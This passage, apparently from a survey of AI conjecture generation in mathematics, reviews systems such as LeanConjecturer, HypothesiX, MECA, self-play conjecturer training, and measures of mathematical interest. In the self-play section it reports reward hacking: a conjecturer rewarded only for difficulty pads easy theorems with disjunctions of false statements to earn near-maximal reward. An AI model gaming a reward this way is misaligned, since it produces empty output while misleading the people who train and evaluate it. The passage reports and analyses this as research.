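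It also let false claims through, because a language model had written the tests. One of Claude's conjectures that passed says that if an element's solubilizer is itself a group, the solubilizer's Frattini subgroup lies inside that of the whole group. A group's Frattini subgroup is the set of elements that belong to all its maximal subgroups, and a maximal subgroup is one that fits inside no larger subgroup except the whole group. The conjecture fails in PSL(2,8), a group with 504 elements. If x is an element that first returns to the identity after nine repetitions, the only maximal subgroup containing x is the group of symmetries of a regular nine-sided polygon. This subgroup has 18 elements and is soluble, so it is x's solubilizer. Its Frattini subgroup has three elements, while that of PSL(2,8) has only the identity. The prompt asked for a search through groups with up to a million elements,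 which should have found this counterexample. The paper also gives a short proof of the conjecture, but the proof only shows that the elements of the solubilizer's Frattini subgroup lie in some of the whole group's maximal subgroups, and the conclusion requires all of them.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and coding errors soon became a smaller problem. In a small follow-up with OpenAI's o1-preview, the code ran for 50 of 51 conjectures, all of them unique. The tests refuted 28 and did not refute the other 22. But Chuharski and colleagues did not think the new conjectures were significantly more interesting than Claude's or Gemini's.

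### Variations on a library

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files of theorems from Lean's library, Mathlib. The prompt asked for as many new theorems as possible, "similar but not identical" to those in the file, with "slight variations in content". The model wrote only the statements. Ordinary code copied the surrounding definitions from the file, because models asked to write everything tended to refer to libraries and lemmas that didn't exist. The process ran for up to 15 rounds, and statements that passed the first two filters were used as examples in the next round.

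The first filter checked that Lean could read each statement, and 10,950 of 12,289 passed. The second used a Lean command to search Mathlib and the system's earlier outputs for a theorem that settled the statement at once, and discarded the statement if it found one. This filter removed by far the most statements, leaving 4,130. The third removed anything that aesop, a standard automatic proof tool, could prove, leaving 3,776.

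Onda and colleagues call these 3,776 statements non-trivial but note that some may be false. Aesop can't prove a false statement, so this filter keeps false statements as well as hard theorems. In one batch of 192 unfiltered topology conjectures, a proving model made 128 attempts at each and proved 47, then 50 after extra training. The other 142 may be false or too hard for that model.

The theorems it did prove were modest. In topology, a set's interior is the set without its boundary, and its closure is the set with its boundary. A set is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. One result Onda and colleagues highlight is that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. Taking the closure of both sides of the inclusion that defines pre-open proves this, because the resulting inclusion is what it means for the closure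 to be semi-open.

The number of conjectures depended heavily on the prompt. Given a Mathlib file with a single theorem, the model produced 412 conjectures when the prompt included the words "as many as possible", and 108 of them passed the filters. Without those words, it produced one, which Lean couldn't read. A success rate per conjecture therefore means little unless one knows how strongly the prompt emphasized quantity.

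A related pipeline sends each conjecture straight to a prover and shows the model earlier proofs. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that this pipeline rediscovered a research-level theorem, though the paper calls the statements it highlights "relatively natural to conjecture".

### A new definition and a score for non-triviality

HypothesiX, introduced in the first section, is meant to go beyond variations. It combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with 71 Mathlib files and an added reasoning layer, and it produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* examines one conversation closely. HypothesiX was prompted for an inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), with the instruction "Something simple yet non-trivial." It responded by defining a new function.

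The idea behind the function is elementary. In every twin prime pair after 3 and 5, the smaller prime leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6, and the larger leaves remainder 1. So there can't be more of these pairs than primes of either kind. Up to 20, three primes leave remainder 5 (5, 11 and 17) and three leave remainder 1 (7, 13 and 19), so there are at most three such pairs. HypothesiX generalised this from 6 to any number Q that is a product of different primes including 2 and 3. For each pair of remainders r and r + 2 that both share no factor with Q, it counts the primes up to x that leave each remainder and takes the smaller count. B_Q(x) is the sum of these smaller counts.

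HypothesiX conjectured that the number of twin pairs up to x is at most B_Q(x) + 2, for every such Q and every x from 7 upwards. The extra 2 has to make up for twin pairs that contain a factor of Q, because B_Q leaves them out. For Q = 30 and Q = 210 there are two such pairs, (3, 5) and (5, 7), and the paper checked both values of Q for x up to a million without finding an exception. But for Q = 2310, which is 210 times the next prime, 11, B_Q also leaves out (11, 13). There are three twin pairs up to x = 13, but B_Q(13) + 2 is only 2, so the conjecture is false.

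*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* says that the conjecture is likely to hold for all Q and x, and that proving it is almost as hard as overcoming the parity problem, a famous obstacle in work on twin primes. It notes that the 2 might be too small for larger Q, and it proves a weaker version in which the constant depends on Q. The new function may still be useful, but the mistake is the same kind that Graffiti could make, since the claim had held in the few cases that someone had tried.

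The paper's test for non-triviality could not have caught the error either. It starts with 18 famous conjectures about primes, each scored by hand from 1 to 10 on six features. A new conjecture gets a weighted average of those scores, with most of the weight on the famous conjectures it most resembles. The test then measures how far this average lies from the centre of the 18, allowing for how the features vary together, and reports the share of the 18 that lie no farther out. The false conjecture fell between the twin prime conjecture and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. Three of the 18 lie closer to the centre, so its score is about 0.17.

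A score of this kind shows how unusual a conjecture's profile is. Chowla's conjecture scores zero because its profile is the most typical, even though, according to the paper, it is widely regarded as harder and deeper than the Riemann hypothesis. The paper states that the score measures neither truth nor provability. Because a new conjecture's features are averages of the features of famous conjectures, a false or easy statement can get good values just by resembling them.

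### Developing a claim together with its argument

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid empty or ill-posed conjectures by working on a proof while still deciding what to claim. Its agents begin with published papers or a broad open problem. One agent proposes a claim and a partial argument for or against it, and others check both. The system records what each argument requires, what it establishes and what gap remains. For example, one argument shows that two optimisation methods end up at nearby points if both stay in a region where certain assumptions hold. The remaining gap is to show that they stay there. MECA removes a claim from its list of open problems if an argument seems to settle it completely, and sends it back for more work if no argument makes real progress.

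MECA produced 100 conjectures in this way. A separate proving system, QED, then had five hours to work on each, given only its statement. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the 54 to technical difficulty. Of the rest, six lacked a necessary assumption, two were ambiguous, and two offered no starting point for a proof.

They count the refutations as successes because a refuted statement was at least precise enough to test. That is reasonable if the aim is to pose good yes-or-no questions. The results are less impressive if the aim is to produce conjectures in the usual sense, which are supposed to be probably true, because 11 of the 46 settled statements were false even though MECA's own agents had already looked for counterexamples. The results are also weak evidence of whether mathematicians would care about the 44 hard statements, because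 AI critics had judged their research value.

### Duplicates, restatements and missing hypotheses

Many systems share the same faults, including duplicate conjectures. Exact duplicates are the easiest to remove, but near-duplicates are harder to catch. In the solubilizer experiment, one of Claude's conjectures repeated another and added a clause at the end. GPT-4o produced separate conjectures that the size of a solubilizer could not exceed, or could not equal, various numbers from a list of 20, including 2, 3, 6 and 8. All of these can count as unique, although a mathematician would probably see them as one idea.

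Conjectures are also often rejected because they restate known results. One of GPT-4o's conjectures was a theorem from its prompt, barely reworded. A search of Mathlib catches a restatement only if someone has already formalized the theorem in Lean, and much research mathematics isn't there. In TxGraffiti, people have to keep the list of known results up to date. In MECA, an agent rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial parameter changes before any further work begins.

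Programs produce small variations partly because some designers ask for them. LeanConjecturer is prompted for them because its main purpose is to produce training material for provers. But Chuharski and colleagues didn't ask for variations, and still found that running more trials and varying the prompt didn't make the conjectures much more diverse. They cite an earlier study by Moa Johansson and Nicholas Smallbone, who found that GPT-4 usually produced the same generic lemmas each time.

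Statements can also have the wrong hypotheses. A missing hypothesis makes a claim false or unprovable, as with MECA's six, while an unnecessary one makes it look more specialised than it is. One of LeanConjecturer's proved theorems assumes that two sets are pre-open and concludes that the interior of their union lies inside the interior of the union's closure. This is true of any two sets, because every set lies inside its own closure. A proof checker still accepts the theorem, since an unused assumption doesn't invalidate a proof.

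### Which context leads to a paper's theorem

Hypotheses also mattered in an experiment on what a model needs to know to arrive at a particular theorem. LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, took 61 main theorems from 12 papers in algebra, geometry, combinatorics and statistics. For each one they removed the theorem and its proof and sorted what was left into six parts:

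- the general setting
- definitions and notation
- the mathematical objects under study
- the constraints on them
- supporting examples and constructions
- possible directions for generalising, which a model suggested

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote one conjecture from all six parts, one from each set of five, and one from each part alone, for a total of 13 per theorem and 793 overall. A model judge, Gemma-4-31B, compared each conjecture with the hidden theorem and gave it separate scores from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the theorem and for its general quality.

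With all six parts, the conjectures averaged 0.93 for quality but only 0.61 for matching the theorem. So the model usually wrote claims that the judge found clear and substantial, but it was much less reliable at finding the particular claim proved in the paper. Of the parts given alone, the objects produced the best match, 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the constraints. But removing the constraints from the full set lowered the match most, by 0.09. LaHue and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the objects what to make a claim about and uses the constraints to narrow down which claim to make. The evidence for the constraints' role is weak, because the effect of removing them just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

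The match scores may also be too high. An audit flagged possible hints of the theorem in 58 of the 61 stripped-down contexts, and the researchers kept all 61 after trying to reduce the hints. In 12 cases the suggested generalisations nearly revealed the theorem. The quality score is even less reliable. A mathematician who rated 15 other conjectures agreed only moderately with Gemma, which scored them 0.16 higher on average. Even a perfect match would show only part of research taste, because the objects, the definitions and most of the assumptions had already been chosen in the papers.

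### Training a conjecturer against a prover

Some systems learn to pose statements by trial and error, using feedback from a prover. In self-play theorem proving, a conjecturer poses statements and a prover tries to prove them. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one language model in both roles. In each round, the conjecturer sees a theorem with its proof and proposes a related statement. The prover makes several attempts, and Lean checks them. The prover trains on the correct proofs. The conjecturer trains on those of its own statements that the prover barely managed to prove and that passed filters for elegance. As the prover improves, statements that used to be hard become easy, so the conjecturer has to find harder ones.

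The method works well for training provers. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems, while the previous best method had proved 13.1%. But the conjecturer is meant to produce useful exercises, which needn't be interesting theorems.

The difference is clear from the reward in a later system, described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and trained for much longer than earlier ones. The prover attempts each new statement eight times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The difficulty part of the conjecturer's reward is 1 − s, with two exceptions. It is zero if s is zero, because the statement may be false or impossible, and zero if s is among the highest 30% in the batch, because the statement is too easy. A statement solved once in eight attempts gets 7/8, the maximum, and one solved four times gets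 at most 1/2.

An easy theorem, P, that the prover always solves earns the conjecturer nothing. But the conjecturer could add seven false statements and claim "P, or the first false statement, or the second", and so on up to the seventh. The new claim is true because P is true. To prove it in Lean, the prover has to pick one of the eight statements and prove that one. If it picks at random, it succeeds about once in eight attempts, and the conjecturer earns close to the maximum for a claim that is harder than P only because of the false statements added to it.

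When Bailey and colleagues trained their conjecturer with a reward for difficulty alone, the share of its statements with an "or" in the conclusion rose to more than 80%, and the conclusions became long and convoluted. These statements stopped helping the prover to improve. Dong and Ma had added their elegance filters to deal with the same tendency. Minimo, a system that starts from axioms alone, also drifted towards longer conjectures rather than deeper ones. Onda and colleagues note that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

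Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain mathematically why counting proved theorems can't solve this. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover under consideration succeeds on both at nearly the same rate. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, the number that the prover can prove grows exponentially, but the whole increase could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. Chen and Li therefore propose also counting the theorems within a fixed number of steps of something the prover can already prove. This rewards variety, because a prover whose six proved theorems are all in one cluster has fewer new ones within reach than a prover whose six are spread out. But the links depend only on how hard theorems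 are for provers, so the measure can't distinguish an important region of mathematics from a dull one of the same size and shape.

Bailey and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They started with 3,323 existing problems and had the conjecturer write simpler problems related to the ones the prover hadn't solved. A third model, the Guide, scored each new statement on its relevance to the unsolved problem and how cleanly it was stated, and they multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty. Statements with an "or" in the conclusion then stayed about as common as in the original problems. After 200 rounds, a prover with 7 billion parameters solved more of the problems than one with 671 billion parameters given four attempts at each.

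Much of the judgment in the Guide's scores came from people. During a long test run, the researchers noted flaws in the generated statements and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The Guide scored each statement only on how tidy it was and whether it would help with a given unsolved problem. Judging whether it would help is like choosing a lemma.

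## How mathematical interest is measured and how well machines predict it

A program that produces thousands of conjectures needs a way to rank them by interest, and most programs use a single number. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava points out that each of the usual measures has obvious counterexamples. Gangloff then compares several of them with the choices of mathematicians who single out theorems in Lean's library, Mathlib. A weighted combination of simple measures matches those choices better than any one measure does.

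### Single-number measures

One common measure of a theorem's interest is the length of its proof divided by the length of its statement. A high ratio means that a few words sum up a lot of reasoning, but dull results can also have high ratios. For example, "1,000,003 is prime" is a very short statement, and the most obvious proof divides the number by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is more interesting but has a lower ratio, because its proof takes only a few lines.

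Some researchers use proof length alone as a sign of difficulty. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* compares a pipeline that showed a model its earlier proofs with another method. The pipeline produced fewer theorems per run on average (106 versus 328), but their proofs were longer, which the paper takes as evidence that the theorems were harder. The pipeline also found a particular research-level theorem in 5 of 20 runs, while the other method never found it.

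*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) proposes a more ambitious measure. It treats a library of theorems as a compressed version of everything that can be proved. A good library is short, and many provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. A theorem is useful if it brings enough new statements within reach to justify its length. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" saves nothing, because the result is about as long as the hundred together. A clumsy variant of a known theorem doesn't help either.

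Computing this for all provable statements would cost far too much, so Bengio and Whitammer suggest looking at how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem. Gangloff turns the idea into a formula for compression gain. If u proofs use a theorem, the gain is

max(u − 1, 0) × (size of the proof) − (size of the statement)

Suppose four proofs use a theorem whose proof has size 50 and whose statement has size 5. Writing out the argument four times would take 200 units. Stating the theorem and proving it once takes 55, which saves 145, or (4 − 1) × 50 − 5. By this formula, Fermat's Last Theorem would score below zero when someone first added it to a library, because no other proof would be using it yet.

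Bengio and Whitammer also expect useful theorems to be surprising. To look for such theorems before they are proved, a program could favour statements whose truth it can't predict. Settling a statement to which it assigns a 50% probability gives it one bit of information, compared with an average of about 0.08 bits for a statement at 99%. But anyone who hasn't computed a distant digit of π would also give it a 50% chance of being even, and the answer would be of no interest.

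Simply counting the later proofs that use a theorem can also mislead. Many proofs may need the fact that x + 0 = x, but it is not a deep result.

The last common measure is a rating from a model judge, a language model that scores each result. MECA's critics are model judges, and researchers also use such judges to rank research proposals. Gangloff prompts a model to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider a result, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark theorem. The score is the average of the digits the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that puts 60% on 6 and 40% on 7 gives a score of 6.4. A program could score well by restating Pythagoras' theorem, because the scale doesn't measure whether a result is new.

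### FERMAT and measures learned by exploring

A program can search for a measure of mathematical interest instead of relying on one chosen by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment for this search. FERMAT treats theory-building as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each choice changes the situation and may earn a reward. The situation is the network of definitions, conjectures and theorems built so far. At each step, the program can make a new definition, state a conjecture, or use an automatic prover to settle one.

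Nine rules produce definitions and four produce conjectures. For example, the program might start with the relation y = x × z. One rule turns this into "there is some z for which y = x × z", which means x divides y. Another rule counts the inputs that satisfy a condition, so it can define the number of divisors of y. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

The program earns one point whenever it reaches one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook on number theory. Most sequences of choices don't come close to any of these, so the program is guided by a measure of interest, a short piece of Python code that scores each new item. GPT-4o-mini writes candidate measures, FERMAT tests them, and the ones that earn the most points serve as examples for the next round. In a version called EvoAbstract, a model also extracts useful pieces of code from the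 best measures and saves them for reuse.

The table shows the average number of target items each approach found in a 60-second run. The third column is for a finite field, a number system with 27 elements, for which the researchers chose 67 target items.

| Measure of interest | Start from zero, "next number" and equality | Start from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
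| Fewest construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 measures | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 measures | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved measure | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Evolved measure with saved code (EvoAbstract) | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The best of the hand-written measures, which came from Colton's HR, favoured items that took few steps to construct. GPT-4o's measures were little better than random choices on average, because they often gave very high scores to irrelevant early items, which led the program away from its targets. Evolution helped a great deal. Saving code made little difference on arithmetic, where EvoAbstract's results varied widely between runs, and seems to have hurt in the other two settings.

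The best result is only about 13% of the 180 items. The programs reached divisibility, powers and primes, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the programs had difficulty finding the textbook's conjectures. Some of the best measures overrated equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements. By the time a program found the primes, its theory had often grown so large that the program seldom did anything useful with them.

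*What makes a theorem interesting?* describes this kind of measure as learned from a program's own exploration, independently of what people select. That is only partly true of FERMAT, because people chose what went into the textbook. This training favors measures that lead back to known elementary mathematics, and nobody has shown that they would also lead to anything new. *Towards Learning a Metric for Mathematical Interestingness* (Verma, 2026) describes unfinished work that also learns a measure to use as a reward, from the network of links in ProofWiki, an online collection of theorems and definitions.

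### What mathematicians single out in Lean's library

Gangloff starts from choices that mathematicians have already made. Mathlib contains 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand, and there are three records of which ones stand out:

- **Marked:** the notes at the top of a file list the theorem among its main results. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
- **Listed:** the theorem appears on one of four lists that people maintain alongside Mathlib, including a well-known list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
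- **Named:** the comment on the theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The three groups hardly overlap. For any two of them, between 3% and 10% of the theorems in at least one group are in both.

Gangloff measured 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. The features of the statement include its length, its number of hypotheses, how hard its wording is for a language model to predict, and how different it is from earlier results. The features of the proof include its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across fields. Gangloff converted each feature to a percentile within the theorem's field, so a long proof gets a lower percentile in a field where most proofs are long.

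The score that predicts a theorem's interest is a weighted sum of its features. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest. Gangloff tested the weights on files that were not used to choose them.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two features, the proof-to-statement ratio with weight 1 and the length of the longest chain with weight 2. Each feature is a percentile written as a number from 0 to 1.

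| Theorem | Ratio | Chain | Score | Marked as a main result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |

AUROC measures how good this ranking is as the probability that a randomly chosen marked theorem scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Here there are six pairs of a marked and an unmarked theorem. A scores higher than C, D and E, while B scores higher than D and E but lower than C. The score therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

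In the real data, Gangloff compared theorems only with others in the same field and averaged the results across fields. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, received each theorem's statement without its name.

| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
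| Later use by other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available at proof time | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Model judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features available at proof time, plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combined features beat each feature alone. They also beat the judge, but the judge had less information. When Gangloff gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and did better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes its advantage on listed theorems to the judge's information about which results people teach and survey, which no measurement of a theorem can supply. Combining the judge with the features works best, so each captures information the other misses.

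Adding later use to the features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so what makes mathematicians single out a theorem is mostly visible before anyone has used it. Difficulty is also a weak predictor. The self-play systems reward a conjecturer for statements that a prover barely manages to prove, but ranking theorems by how often a prover failed on them gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

A filter with an AUROC of 0.783 would still let a lot of dull theorems through, because only about 14 in every 1,000 theorems in the library are marked. In a batch of 1,000 with the same proportion, a marked theorem would on average have more than 200 unmarked ones ranked above it.

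### Shared and individual preferences

The three groups of theorems come from different people with different purposes, so those people's preferences could have differed considerably. To find out, Gangloff split each group's weights into a part shared by all three groups and a part specific to that group. If the shared weights alone rank a group's theorems almost as well as the full weights do, most of the preference is common to all three groups.

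For marked theorems, the shared weights give an AUROC of 0.758 and the full weights give 0.783. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights keep 91% of the full weights' gain over chance (0.258 of 0.283). They keep 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that differ from earlier ones and to those whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several fields.

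Gangloff fitted separate weights for each mathematical field, but they predicted no better than weights pooled across fields. Individual mathematicians do differ a little. Gangloff estimated personal weights for 500 prolific authors of research papers from which of their results they chose to state in the introduction, making one estimate from each half of an author's papers. The two estimates for the same author had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for estimates from two different authors. Personal taste is therefore stable enough to detect, but small compared with the taste mathematicians share.

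These percentages apply only to preferences that the 15 features can express. A disagreement between two mathematicians about which proofs are beautiful would count as noise if beauty had nothing to do with length, depth or novelty. The people who mark, list and name theorems also had much the same education. Two other formal libraries, built by different communities, provide a partial check. In one, Metamath, the weights from Mathlib ranked theorems from the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (0.769 against 0.778). But they did worse than chance (0.416) on Metamath's results with names that don't refer to a person, most of which are elementary laws such as the commutative law.

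All this gives some support to Gowers's view that interest depends on features a program could learn, but it doesn't affect Braverman's argument that people should decide what matters.

### From proved theorems to new claims

Deciding what to prove is harder than ranking the theorems in Mathlib. A conjecture has no proof, so the proof features aren't available. With the features of the statement alone, the AUROC drops to 0.674 for marked theorems, 0.800 for listed ones and 0.793 for named ones. Also, somebody thought even the unmarked theorems in the comparison were worth stating, proving and adding to a library, while a conjecture generator is likely to produce some much worse statements.

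Being singled out is also an imperfect sign of interest. Gangloff notes that a famous author's result gets cited and named more often than an equally interesting one by a lesser-known author, and that a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. The models used as judges, Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama 3.1, which Gangloff used as a check, both date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

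In some tests, Gangloff trained the weights on the lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025, then ranked the theorems that were in Mathlib but not yet on a list. Theorems that people added to a list later tended to rank high, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 for the features and 0.85 to 0.89 for the judge. But most of the additions were classical results such as Roth's theorem, so these tests mainly measured how well the rankings predicted which established results curators would add.

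Gangloff ran a better test of lasting value by trying to predict which numbered results in 4,244 research papers later papers would cite. The features and the judge together scored only 0.601. Two simple facts did better, at 0.625: whether the authors had stated the result in the introduction, and which label they had given it (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma). The scores may be low partly because ordinary papers, unlike Lean, don't spell out everything a proof depends on. Memory of the papers doesn't seem to have helped the judge, since it predicted which results authors put in the introduction slightly better for papers that appeared after its release than for older ones.

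New definitions are even harder to judge. Mathlib's notes also list main definitions, and the features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609. The judge reached 0.549, close to chance. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. When a program such as HypothesiX invents a function, there may be no reliable way to tell whether it is valuable until someone has used it.

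Conjecture generators also produce many small variations on known theorems, so Gangloff tested whether the measures could pick a real theorem out of a group of near-copies. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial rewordings of 1,467 theorems, and Gangloff kept only the variants that an automatic prover confirmed. Choosing at random would find the real theorem in 21% of the groups, and the judge ranked it first in 34%. Weights fitted for this task ranked it first in 55%, but mostly because of a feature that measures how expected a statement is after the preceding text in its file. That text led up to the real theorem, so it indicated which statement was the original. Without this information, the figure fell to 33%.

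Even that modest gain seems to come from learning how the language model writes its variants. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training and removed the features that most directly reveal how a variant was made, the weights ranked the special case above the real theorem in 84% of pairs. Measures that can distinguish a main theorem from a minor lemma may therefore be of little help in choosing among many versions of the same idea, which would be a problem for systems like LeanConjecturer, whose prompt asks for slight variations.

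### How people and models rate problems

*A Matter of Interest* reports how two groups of people rated mathematical problems, whereas Gangloff inferred preferences from what mathematicians had done. The first group was 63 people with college-level mathematics, recruited online. Each rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. The problems came from American school competitions or were variants that the researchers wrote. The second group was 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who rated past Olympiad problems and said what makes a problem interesting to them.

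Twelve language models from five families, including GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1 and several Mistral models, rated the same problems, usually 20 times each. The researchers compared average ratings using R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. R² between the models and the online group ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. A model can exceed 0.72 because averages over half the people are noisier than averages over all of them.

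This is good agreement, but the test used only 18 problems. The researchers included one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", as an example of a boring problem, and a single problem that nearly everyone rates low can raise R² considerably.

The models were worse at reproducing how much people disagree. Suppose half the raters give a problem 20 and the other half give it 80, while a model gives it 50 every time. The averages are the same, but every human rating is 30 points away from the model's. The researchers measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other, or 30 in this example. The distance between two halves of the human group averaged 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9.

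A narrow spread is unsurprising, because 20 ratings from one model are not much like ratings from 20 people. Mixing ratings from several models reduced the distance to about 9, as close as the two halves of the human group were to each other. The spread matters if a judge will choose research problems, because a judge that reproduces only the average opinion would have poorly rated most of Szegedy's best work, which others first dismissed.

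The reasoning models (which write out a long chain of thought before they answer) also came close to treating "hard" and "interesting" as the same thing, unlike most people. The R² between their ratings of difficulty and interest was 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 for an individual person.

The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched the participants' only weakly. The Olympiad participants rated the importance of factors such as a simple and elegant statement on a four-point scale from "not important" to "very important". For each factor, their answers covered the whole scale. The researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models used only one or two points for any given factor. Only two of the Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

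In a final experiment, three models wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand. A new group of 30 people, who didn't know that models had written the problems, rated how interesting they were. Each model's problems averaged between 59 and 63 out of 100. People liked o3's problems about as much as Mistral 7B's, although o3's own ratings had been furthest from the human ones and Mistral 7B's had been closest. But the models were much worse at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with the human ratings (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. *A Matter of Interest* suggests that this may be because models write different kinds of problems from people. If so, a model that judges human mathematics well could be much less reliable at filtering what another model has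 produced.

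## How often AI resolves problems that people chose

When people choose the problems, researchers can calculate a hit rate, the number of accepted results divided by the number of attempts. In 2026 the published rates for unsolved mathematical problems ranged from about 3% to more than 50%. A rate means little unless the reader knows who picked the problems, how much each attempt could cost and what counted as a solution.

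### One company's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers report solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's breakdown, in which the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 problems.

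One paper made remarkable partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis by proving that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is still far from the hypothesis's bound of one half, but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's view that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

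*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. The zeta function paper was an exception, and they infer that it took far more. The average excludes what OpenAI spent on the roughly 3,600 problems where the model made no progress.

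OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems, and report that the solved ones include 90 of the top 500 in an AI-made ranking of mathematics problems. OpenAI therefore solved at least 18% of the problems it tried from the top 500, which is about twice its overall rate. The company may have spent more on famous problems, or famous problems may come with more published work to build on, but outsiders can't tell without the full list of attempts.

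Sources also differ on how many results have a formal check. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Xena wrote in November that around 45% of the papers came with "some Lean code". Timing may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. The figures also measure different things, because some of the code doesn't prove the paper's main result. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes Xena's estimate that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. If the same proportion holds across all the papers, at most about 39% of them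 have a Lean proof of their main result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. These 17 are 2.4% of the papers, but four days was far too short for experts to read most of the other 705.

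### New conjectures and easy counterexamples

Famous problems are a small and unusual share of the open problems in mathematics. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues tested models on ordinary conjectures. They built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from mathematics papers recently posted online. Language models removed conjectures that seemed to be settled already or that the papers mentioned only as background, leaving 1,924. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate the sample.

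OpenAI's models attempted the 200 conjectures in three rounds. The second and third rounds covered only the conjectures still unresolved, and the later models could read the earlier attempts.

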